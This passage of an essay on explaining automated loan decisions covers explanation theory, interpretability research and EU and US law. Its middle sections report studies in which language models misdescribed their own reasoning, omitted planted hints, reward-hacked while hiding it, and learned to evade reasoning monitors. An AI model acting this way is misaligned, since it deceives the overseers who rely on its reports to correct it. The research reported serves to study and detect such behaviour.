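Robbins agrees that a bank must explain why it refuses a loan, and he concludes that it should not leave this decision to opaque machine learning. But he thinks the principle of explicability exists mainly for the person using the algorithm, who must be able to overrule it, and he treats an applicant's wish to contest a decision as a separate matter. The applicant also needs an explanation to contest a refusal, however, because she may know something that the bank does not. If Dana has receipts for the two payments that the bank recorded as missed, she can correct the error only if someone tells her that those payments counted against her.

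### Drugs that worked before anyone knew how

Another argument against demanding explanations comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. Plausible theories can also be mistaken. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much of the breast as possible because they believed this would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials proved them wrong. On this view, a hospital should judge a diagnostic model as it would a drug, by whether careful tests show that it works for its intended use.

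If so, choosing a readable model over a more accurate black box could cost lives. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, respond to the charge that this choice is a "lethal prejudice" by pointing out that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems even if black boxes are more accurate. An accurate model does patients no good if their doctors ignore it. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* suggests that a hospital might not have to choose, since even approximate explanations can help clinicians make more accurate decisions with a black box.

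The comparison with drugs is strongest where people can see the result. If aspirin does not relieve a patient's headache, he and his doctor will find out and can try something else. But if a bank wrongly refuses Dana a loan, she never gets the chance to show that she would have repaid it, so the mistake stays hidden unless she can challenge the decision.

A doctor who does not know how aspirin works can still say that she prescribed it to a patient because he had a headache and his records listed no allergy to it. If the records are wrong, he can tell her. Dana needs the same kind of answer about her loan, so that she can check whether the bank had the right facts about her. She could not learn that from the network's average accuracy, and she does not need an account of every step in the network.

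### Krishnan and judging by results

In *Against Interpretability*, Pedeferri (2021) summarises a paper of the same name by the philosopher Maya Krishnan. Krishnan agrees with Lipton that "interpretability" is ill-defined, and adds that people usually want it as a means to something else, such as justified decisions or freedom from discrimination. If they treat a lack of interpretability as the problem, they may overlook other ways of reaching those goals. For example, an auditor can compare how often a bank refuses Black and white applicants with similar finances without knowing how the bank's model works. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* also recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, because the explanations people want may be impossible to extract.

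Such a comparison is often better evidence of discrimination than a list of feature weights, which a dishonest bank can manipulate. But it cannot show whether the bank decided an individual case correctly. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 3 per cent of creditworthy applicants in every racial group. An audit of its outcomes would find no disparity, but each applicant wrongly refused would still have good reason to object.

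Krishnan's advice to start from the goal also applies here. If the goal is to let Dana contest the refusal, the bank must tell her what it believed about her, which of those facts led to the refusal, and why it thinks they should count. A counterfactual covers only the second. Selbst and Barocas report that even Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who favour counterfactual explanations, concede that people probably need to understand the logic of a decision to contest it.

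Selbst and Barocas add that telling applicants how to get a better result takes the bank's rules for granted and makes a bad outcome the applicant's responsibility. Dana's brother could install another browser and get his loan. To contest the refusal, he would have to ask why the bank considers an applicant's browser at all, and someone at the bank would have to answer.

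## Explanations written by language models and accounts of their internal mechanisms

Suppose the bank replaces its network with a language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model reads Dana's application and refuses her. When she asks why, it writes that her two missed payments made her too great a risk. This is much closer to what people want from an explanation than a list of weights. But the model produced the reason in the same way as the refusal, by predicting text, so the reason may be plausible without being faithful to the process that led to the refusal.

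### How a model added 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes a model that gave a false account of its own arithmetic. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got this answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as children learn at school.

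The researchers found two calculations running side by side inside the network, neither of which carried a 1. One estimated the sum from the rough size of the two numbers. The other found the exact last digit, much as a person might look up 6 and 9 in a table and read off 5. Together these are enough to give the answer. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, for example, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

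Nobody could have discovered this by checking the model's sums, because both methods give 95. The model's account is a good justification of the answer, since anyone can follow the steps and confirm it, but it is wrong as a description of what the model did. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of adding during training.

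### Sarkar's argument

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the reasons language models give for their outputs are not explanations. When a user asks a model why it produced an output, the model runs again and generates text that suits the request. An explanation of how the model produced the output would have to draw on the training data, weights or internal activity involved. If the model cannot access this information when it generates its reply, the reply cannot be based on it. Sarkar thinks the same is true when a user asks for the answer and the reason together. He calls these statements "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

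Sarkar's argument is weakest in its assumption that a model can't access information about how it reached its answer when it writes the reason. In a typical language model, the calculation for each new word can use some of the intermediate results from earlier words, so some of this information may still be available. Experiments are needed to show whether a model uses it. Sarkar cites several in which models misdescribed the reasons for their outputs, so his warning is well supported even if accurate self-explanation is possible in principle.

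Sarkar counts LIME and SHAP as real explanations because they have a concrete connection to the model's behaviour. This is generous to LIME, which never looks inside the model. But LIME's results at least depend on tests of the model, whereas a language model can state a reason without anyone running a test.

Sarkar illustrates the danger with the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. When they asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it replied that they were and could be found in legal databases. Sarkar wants systems to display a warning that they cannot explain their own behaviour, and then to offer arguments for and against the output, which he thinks can help people evaluate it. If a model writes a spreadsheet formula, for instance, the user mainly needs to know what the formula does, not how the network produced it.

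Dana needs to know how the model reached its decision. The bank can check the stated reason by running the model again without the missed payments, as it would to check a list of weights.

### Tests with planted hints

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. Sarkar's argument is weaker for these models because they use this text as input when generating the answer. The answer can therefore depend on the written reasoning, but also on things it leaves out.

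Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, measured such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, probably because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Both mentioned it less often on harder questions. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space.

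Chen and colleagues also trained a model in settings where it could earn points by exploiting a planted flaw instead of solving the problem. It learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99 per cent of prompts, but in five of the six settings it mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

These tests can only detect whether the reasoning leaves out an influence that the researchers planted. Reasoning that mentions the hint may still misdescribe how the model used it, so the percentages are best read as an upper limit on how often the reasoning was faithful in these cases.

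### A penalty that fell on the reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the task as intended, accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent at the end.

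Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more common. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46.

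In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading process, these words stayed about as frequent. This is good evidence that the penalty taught the model to stop mentioning shortcuts. But it was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

| Test | Share of cases in which the reasoning mentioned the influence |
|---|---|
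| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, planted hints | 25% |
| DeepSeek R1, planted hints | 39% |
| Google's training run, shortcuts at the start | 88.8% |
| Google's training run, shortcuts at the end | 63.6% |

The higher figures for Google's run do not show that reasoning became more faithful between 2025 and 2026, because the models and tasks were different. A model can adopt a hinted answer without writing anything down, but it may have to work out a complicated shortcut in writing. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* summarises Google's results for its new model of that name, which can often evade people who monitor its reasoning but gets worse at hard tasks when it does. That finding fits this explanation.

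Google says it avoids training directly against the systems that monitor its models' reasoning, so that the reasoning stays informative. This may not be enough to keep it faithful. The experiments in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* added a common training penalty for drifting too far from the model's original behaviour. The models still learned to take shortcuts, but their reasoning falsely described an effort to solve the problem. The penalty may have preserved the style of the original reasoning while the solutions changed. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, adds that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was exceptionally good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the benchmark for this ability did not exist yet.

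### Finding a mechanism and testing it

Researchers discovered the false account of addition by looking inside the model, which is the work of mechanistic interpretability.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, describe a study of how an image network called InceptionV1 detects curves. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues carried it out in several steps:

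1. **Decomposition.** They generated the images that most excited each unit in the first five layers, and grouped the units by what they seemed to detect, such as lines, colour contrasts or curves.
2. **Localisation.** They followed the connections back from the curve detectors towards the input. Units that detect small striped patterns fed into line detectors, which in turn fed into the curve detectors.
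3. **Ruling out an alternative.** The units might have been detecting particular curved objects instead of curves in general. The researchers therefore tested them on artificial curves, and they responded whatever the colour or fill.
4. **Recomposition.** One researcher built a curve detector with the same structure by setting its weights by hand. It responded to images in much the same way as the original.

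The original circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but the researchers could describe its method in a few sentences. Kästner and Crook consider the rebuilt version a severe test, one that the proposed mechanism would probably have failed if it were wrong. The test is stronger because the rebuilt version copies the structure found in the original as well as its behaviour. Matching behaviour alone would not be enough, since two programs can multiply in different ways and always give the same answers.

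A more direct test is to change an internal part of the original network while it runs. Researchers compare the normal output *f*(*x*) with the output after they replace *h*, the internal activity that supposedly matters, with another value *h*′. The bank makes the same kind of comparison when it removes Dana's missed payments from the input.

TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes how Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to complete a rhyme. The first line ended in "grab it", and Claude's second line ended in "rabbit". Activity representing "rabbit" was present before Claude began the second line. When the researchers suppressed it, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added activity representing "green", Claude wrote a line ending in "green". Claude's choice of final word therefore depended on this activity.

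The account of addition makes similar predictions. If researchers replaced the last-digit activity for 36 + 59 with the activity from a sum ending in 4, and left the estimate unchanged, the model should answer 94. If it still answered 95, the result would be hard to interpret, because either the account would be wrong or another part of the network would have made up for the change. An answer of 94 would not rule out other accounts, since *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found many incompatible explanations that met the same strict criteria.

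### The case for mechanisms as explanations

Kästner and Crook accept that LIME and counterfactual explanations can answer narrow questions well. They object that such methods do not show how a system works as a whole, and so do not help people predict what it will do in unfamiliar conditions. Their example is CLIP, a network that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified it as a phone. A saliency map could highlight the label without showing why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Someone who knew this could predict that other labels would cause similar mistakes.

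Rabiza (2024) makes a related case in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, drawing on philosophers who explain an outcome by the parts and activities that produce it. In a neural network, these parts might be single units, groups of units or patterns of activity. Rabiza applies this approach to image and language models and argues that it can reveal what simpler methods miss.

Accounts of a language model's internal mechanisms can explain an output, whereas a surrogate only explicates the model. This is because the accounts describe internal steps that the output depended on, and researchers can test that dependence. But researchers also have to describe each part in familiar words, which is itself a kind of explication. For example, suppressing the activity labeled "rabbit" changes the rhyme in a model's poem, but the label might be too narrow if the same activity also represents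 hares.

The curve detectors are also a favourable example because they are in an early layer that detects simple shapes. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the team had found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Understanding the early layers did not give the team the account of the whole system that Kästner and Crook want.

### Whether there is anything to understand

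In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define mechanistic interpretability as producing explanations that concern the model itself, describe something real inside it, trace causes step by step, and could turn out to be false. Such research can succeed only if trained networks contain a structure that people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption explanatory optimism and treat it as a conjecture.

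Training rewards a network for accurate predictions, not for being understandable, so the conjecture is not guaranteed to be true. The successes with curves and rhymes show that it holds for some behaviours. But researchers publish the mechanisms they manage to find, so these successes are weak evidence of how much of a network is understandable.

For years the main reason for pessimism was that single neurons, the units of a network, seemed to respond to several unrelated concepts. The leading explanation was **superposition**, the idea that a network representing more concepts than it has neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly and trained a second model to break up the network's activity into a larger number of "features", hoping each would have one meaning.

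### Replacement models as approximations

Anthropic's accounts of addition and rhyming both came from studying a replacement model, which only approximates the original network. Rudin had earlier objected to explaining a black box with a surrogate that agrees with it in 90 per cent of cases. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), which sets out the replacement method, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues report that their largest replacement for a small research model chose the same next word as the original only about half the time.

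To study a particular prompt, researchers add a correction at each layer so that the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original. They also copy the original's attention pattern, which determines how much it draws on each earlier word. The corrections and the attention pattern remain unexplained, and the match is no evidence that the original model uses the replacement's features, because the corrections guarantee it.

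The comparison with a bank's surrogate is not quite fair, however, because a decision tree fitted to the bank's outputs has no information about the network's internal steps, whereas Anthropic's replacement imitates the activity at each layer. More importantly, the researchers can intervene on the original model, as they did with "rabbit". They can therefore use the approximation to generate hypotheses and test them on the original, so a hypothesis that passes is supported by more than the approximation.

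### The dispute over single neurons

In October 2026 Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers may not need replacement models because most neurons are understandable. He helped find some of the original evidence for superposition but now thinks he misread it. The most famous example was a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports his new explanation, which is that both contain a V shape. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it.

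Anyone who looks for something that cats and cars have in common will probably find it, so the V shape could be just a plausible story. The pool table and the round shapes are better evidence because the story makes predictions about them that could have failed.

Cammarata also examined Qwen3-32B, an open language model. He counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, as two "poles". In a preliminary audit, roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. A job can be fairly broad. One neuron came to detect "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata argues that neurons grow by adding related meanings in this way. He acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included.

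In a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, only about 1.7 per cent of a model's neurons had seemed interpretable. Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent is not a like-for-like comparison. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* offers a fairer one, reporting that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of 500 randomly chosen neurons from the 2023 model, GPT-2 XL. The network has not changed, so the increase must come from better tools, a looser standard or both. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, suspects the standard, objecting that Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely.

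Research at Anthropic by Shone and Dunlap (2026) gives Cammarata some independent support. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" when the text is about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper, and also when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its contribution is the same in both cases, although it seems to mix computing with religion when judged by what activates it. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This finding is narrower than Cammarata's claim, because a neuron that never adds two concepts at once might still add different ones on different occasions.

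Shone and Dunlap's second paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tests whether neurons are useful in practice. Adjusting selected neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as methods that require extra training, but the neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text. Shone and Dunlap also tested "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Most seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Evidence from inside the network can help distinguish a model that has forgotten a fact from one that merely fails to state it, since both may give the same answers in a test.

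Even if most neurons are understandable individually, their combined effect may not be. In Nanda's invented example, a neuron for pointed objects forms part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Someone who had labelled both neurons correctly would miss this. Ruling out a dangerous mechanism is therefore harder than explaining one output.

### Mechanisms too large to grasp

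A complete account of a mechanism might still be too long to understand. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that few neurons matter at any one moment. In one model, they kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the active parts of each layer, and its prediction error rose by 2.9 per cent.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this kind of test on 23 open models, asking how many neurons each had to keep to stay within the same 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has far more neurons in total, so the number it needed for each token (a word or part of a word) was about twenty times higher. On this measure, a full account of a single prediction gets longer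 as models grow, even though a larger part of the network can be ignored.

Anthropic's researchers ran into this problem on much smaller tasks than a loan decision. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that tracing a prompt of tens of words could take a few hours. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Olah's worry that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

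Erasmus and colleagues would say that a mechanism with a million parts still explains the output, even if no one understands it. But Kästner and Crook want an account that people can use to predict and control a system, so one that no one understands would not serve their purpose. Researchers usually deal with this by summarising the mechanism, as Olah's team did when they reduced 50,000 parameters to a few sentences. Such a summary leaves out details, and researchers have to test whether those details matter.

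If the bank traced the mechanism that led the model to refuse Dana, it would likewise have to choose what to tell her. An engineer might want to know which neurons combined her income with her missed payments. Dana could learn more from a short statement that the model treated two payments as missed, provided the bank had confirmed, by changing that entry, that the decision depended on it.

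## What the law asks for when it requires an explanation

Whether the bank has to explain its refusal to Dana depends on where she applied. In the European Union, she could rely on up to three laws, each worded differently. In the United States, a rule from the 1970s would require the lender to tell her its main reasons. These laws do not prescribe a technique such as LIME, so courts and regulators have had to work out what a company with a complicated model must tell the people it turns down.

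### What the GDPR provides

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, deals with automated decisions in several places. Article 22(1) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Article 22(2) allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. Under Article 22(3), a company that relies on a contract or on consent must provide safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision.

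That list does not include an explanation. The word appears in Recital 71, part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but is not binding by itself. The recital gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of an automated decision. The safeguards it lists include a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment".

Articles 13, 14 and 15 are binding, but their wording is vaguer. A company that makes such decisions must give people "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing. Article 13 applies when the company collects the data from the person, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere. Article 15(1)(h) lets a person ask for the same information later, so Dana could ask after the refusal.

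### The dispute of 2016 to 2018

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in 2016 that the new law would in effect create a "right to explanation". They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions. For example, a reader might learn from it which features matter most, or whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan when the applicant is from a minority.

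Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed. They distinguished explanations of how a system works in general from explanations of one decision, and then argued as follows:

1. Article 22(3) does not mention an explanation, and Recital 71 is not binding.
2. Articles 13 and 14 apply when a company obtains the data. It has not yet made a decision then, so it can only describe the system in general.
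3. Article 15 uses the same words and refers to "envisaged" consequences, so it also requires only a general description.

On their reading, the GDPR contained a limited right to be informed. The bank would have had to tell Dana that it used income and payment records to estimate risk, but not why it refused her.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered in the same year that information is "meaningful" only if it means something to the person who receives it, and that it should help her use her other rights. They also rejected the sharp distinction between explaining the system and explaining a decision, because someone who fully understands a deterministic model and knows the inputs can work out the output. This is true of the three CORELS rules. The argument is less convincing for a neural network, because a general description that Dana could read would not be detailed enough for her to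 calculate her own result.

The disagreement lasted for years. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, still cited scholars on both sides.

### A refused phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract that would have cost her 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment in which Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she could not afford it.

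CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, claiming that a trade secret exempted it from telling her more. It had sent her a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In 2019 a federal court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at the score.

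CK still received nothing more, and the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the company had done enough. She challenged this decision before the Administrative Court in Vienna, which noticed that the information the company had sent her suggested very good credit standing, although the assessment had found her unable to pay 10 euros a month. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what a company must disclose and whether the person must be able to check it.

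Dun & Bradstreet might have argued that it had made no decision, because the phone operator had turned CK away. The Court had already ruled out that argument in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. According to *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for the Austrian government, the Court held that an agency that automatically calculates a person's probability of repaying makes an automated decision itself if another company's choice to deal with that person depends heavily on the result. Without this rule, a lender could say that its staff made the decision, and the agency could say that it had only supplied a number.

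In CK's case the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of its result. This covers both kinds of explanation that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had distinguished. The Court relied on the law's purpose, reasoning that people cannot properly use their right to contest an automated decision if they do not understand the reasons for it.

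The company must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form, so that she can understand which of her data it used. The Court ruled that sending a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. But a company cannot excuse itself on the grounds that its system is complicated.

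The Vienna court's expert had recommended giving CK the data used, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list scores it had calculated with the same rule during the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. The Court of Justice did not adopt these recommendations. It required the company to explain how it had reached the actual result, including any difference between that result and the one it had sent her.

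The Court also held that if a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a rule that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The Court found this incompatible with the GDPR because a country cannot fix the result of the weighing in advance. A company can therefore no longer avoid this review by calling its model secret, though the person may still never see the details.

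### Two newer European rights

The GDPR covers only decisions that are solely automated, though the SCHUFA ruling reads this broadly. The newer Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, sets a lower threshold for consumer loans. Its Article 18(8) applies whenever the assessment of a borrower "involves" automated processing of personal data. *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) credits the legal scholar Łukasz Górski with pointing out this difference. If a loan officer at Dana's bank reviewed every estimate before signing the refusal, Dana might lose her GDPR right but would keep her right under the directive.

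She could ask for human intervention, which includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance, and its effects on the decision. She could also give her own view and ask the bank to review the assessment and the refusal.

The third right comes from the EU AI Act's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024). It applies when an organisation makes a decision about a person "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring that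 denies people a loan as an example of a high-risk use.

Recital 171 of the Act describes the right as covering decisions based mainly on the system's output. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue for a broader reading, in which Article 86 should cover any use of a system that is liable to influence the outcome substantially. They note that the SCHUFA ruling had already removed much of the need for a separate right, and reason that legislators must have meant to add something to the GDPR.

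It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The original date was 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. For uses such as credit scoring, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027 (Council of the European Union, 2026). Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendment does not give it a new date, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026.

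However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk have been postponed, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms. A bank could argue that no credit model will count as high-risk before December 2027, so Article 86 would not apply to any of them until then. The Polish newspaper Dziennik.pl (2026) seems to assume something similar, because it tells readers that until that date their rights may come from other laws, such as the GDPR and credit law.

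The amended Article 111(2) also exempts from the Act most high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that installed a network in 2026 and then left it unchanged might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86.

This would make little difference to Dana, because Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and the other two laws cover her loan. It could matter more to a job applicant whom a recruiter rejected after reading a software-generated ranking.

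| European law | When it applies | What the person can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved, which the Court reads as a right to an explanation |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | A clear and comprehensible explanation, and a review of the decision |
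| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

### The American duty to give reasons

The United States has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions. However, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific, principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. A lender cannot meet this requirement by saying only that she failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards.

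The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. If the age of her car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it, even if she cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. Dana's brother would learn that his browser had counted against him, but the lender would not have to say why it considers browsers.

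For scorecards, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to select the reasons. The lender can report the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average, either among people who only just passed or among all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results.

The two comparisons can rank the reasons differently. Suppose an applicant gets 5 points for her payment record and 10 for her income. If applicants who only just passed averaged 30 points for payment record and 25 for income, she is 25 points short on the first and 15 on the second, so her payment record is the main reason. If all applicants averaged 20 and 40, she is 15 and 30 points short, and the main reason becomes her income. SHAP has the same problem because its attributions also depend on the cases chosen for comparison.

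A neural network does not assign separate points to each factor, so a lender that uses one may use a post-hoc method to find the reasons for a decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said in a 2022 circular that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. The Bureau added that post-hoc methods only approximate a model, so a lender that uses them must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible for some models.

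In 2023 the Bureau warned lenders against simply picking the closest item from its sample list of reasons. If a lender refuses someone credit because its algorithm counted her profession against her, a notice giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably break the rule. The duty to give accurate reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, which these circulars interpret, so it would remain even if the Bureau withdrew the circulars.

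### Faithful, intelligible and open to challenge

The requirements set by the Court of Justice of the European Union correspond closely to distinctions that researchers in explainable AI draw, although the Court did not use their vocabulary. The words "actually applied" require an explanation to be faithful to the model. A bank would fail this requirement if it blamed Dana's postcode because a surrogate model used it, when the bank's own network never used postcodes, however often the two models agreed. Regulation B has the same effect because it limits the reasons a lender can give to factors the lender actually considered.

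The requirement that an explanation be concise and intelligible concerns understanding. A printout of every weight would be accurate, and Erasmus and colleagues might accept it as part of an explanation that Dana does not understand. For the Court, an account she cannot follow does not explain the decision to her. The Court is therefore closer to Miller's view that an explanation has to suit the person who receives it.

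The right to contest a decision concerns whether the decision was justified. To use it, Dana needs something to dispute, such as a wrong fact or an unreasonable criterion. But the Court required companies to say which principles they applied, not to show that those principles were good. If a bank truthfully told Dana's brother that his browser had counted against him, it might have met its duty to explain, but he would still have to argue that the rule was unreasonable.

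The first two demands conflict when a model is complicated. A short statement about a large network must leave something out, and the omission can make it misleading. The Court gave no test for how much a company may leave out. It did suggest that an explanation of credit profiling could be clear enough if it told the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

### Counterfactual explanations

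That suggestion resembles a proposal by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018). Wachter had denied that the GDPR contained a right to explanation, but she and her colleagues thought companies should still give people useful explanations. They wanted these to help people understand a decision, contest it, or change their situation to get a better result. A statement such as "if your income had been $45,000, we would have approved the loan" could help with all three, and a bank could make it without publishing its model.

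Their method looks for the nearest application that the model would accept, so it needs a way to compare dollars of income with missed payments. They suggest dividing each change by how much applicants typically differ on that feature:

*d*(*x*, *c*) = Σ |*x*<sub>*k*</sub> − *c*<sub>*k*</sub>| / MAD<sub>*k*</sub>.

Here *x* is the real application, *c* is the altered one, and the sum runs over every feature *k*. MAD is the median absolute deviation, the middle value when applicants are ranked by their distance from the median applicant. A change of $10,000 therefore counts as small if incomes vary widely and large if most people earn about the same.

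Dana's application listed an income of $28,000 and two missed payments. The table shows three changes to it that would have got her the loan. It gives the distances for two groups of applicants, using an assumed MAD of 1 for missed payments.

| Change to Dana's application | New estimate | Distance if the MAD for income is $10,000 | Distance if it is $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of $45,000 | 19% | 1.7 | 3.4 |
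| No missed payments | 17% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| One missed payment and an income of $36,000 | 19% | 1.8 | 2.6 |

If the bank reported only the nearest change, it would tell Dana about her income in the first case and about her missed payments in the second, even though only the other applicants differ between the cases and the network and her application are the same. Both statements would be true, but if she heard only about her income, she might never learn that the bank had recorded two missed payments. She then couldn't show the receipts proving that she had paid.

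Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggested giving people several different counterfactuals, because one may not be enough. This would fit the judgment better, because the Court wants people to understand which of their data a company used. A single counterfactual about income does not tell Dana whether the bank also used her address or her age.

Even several counterfactuals would not show how the network treats other people, so they cannot show whether it discriminates, as Wachter and her colleagues accept. They also give no reason why a factor should count. They are useful as advice only if the bank keeps the same model and limit until Dana applies again, and if she can make the change. She cannot undo last year's missed payments, although she can wait until they drop out of the record.

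Counterfactuals do have one clear advantage over surrogates, because a regulator could check each one by running the altered application through the real network.

### When the parties want different things

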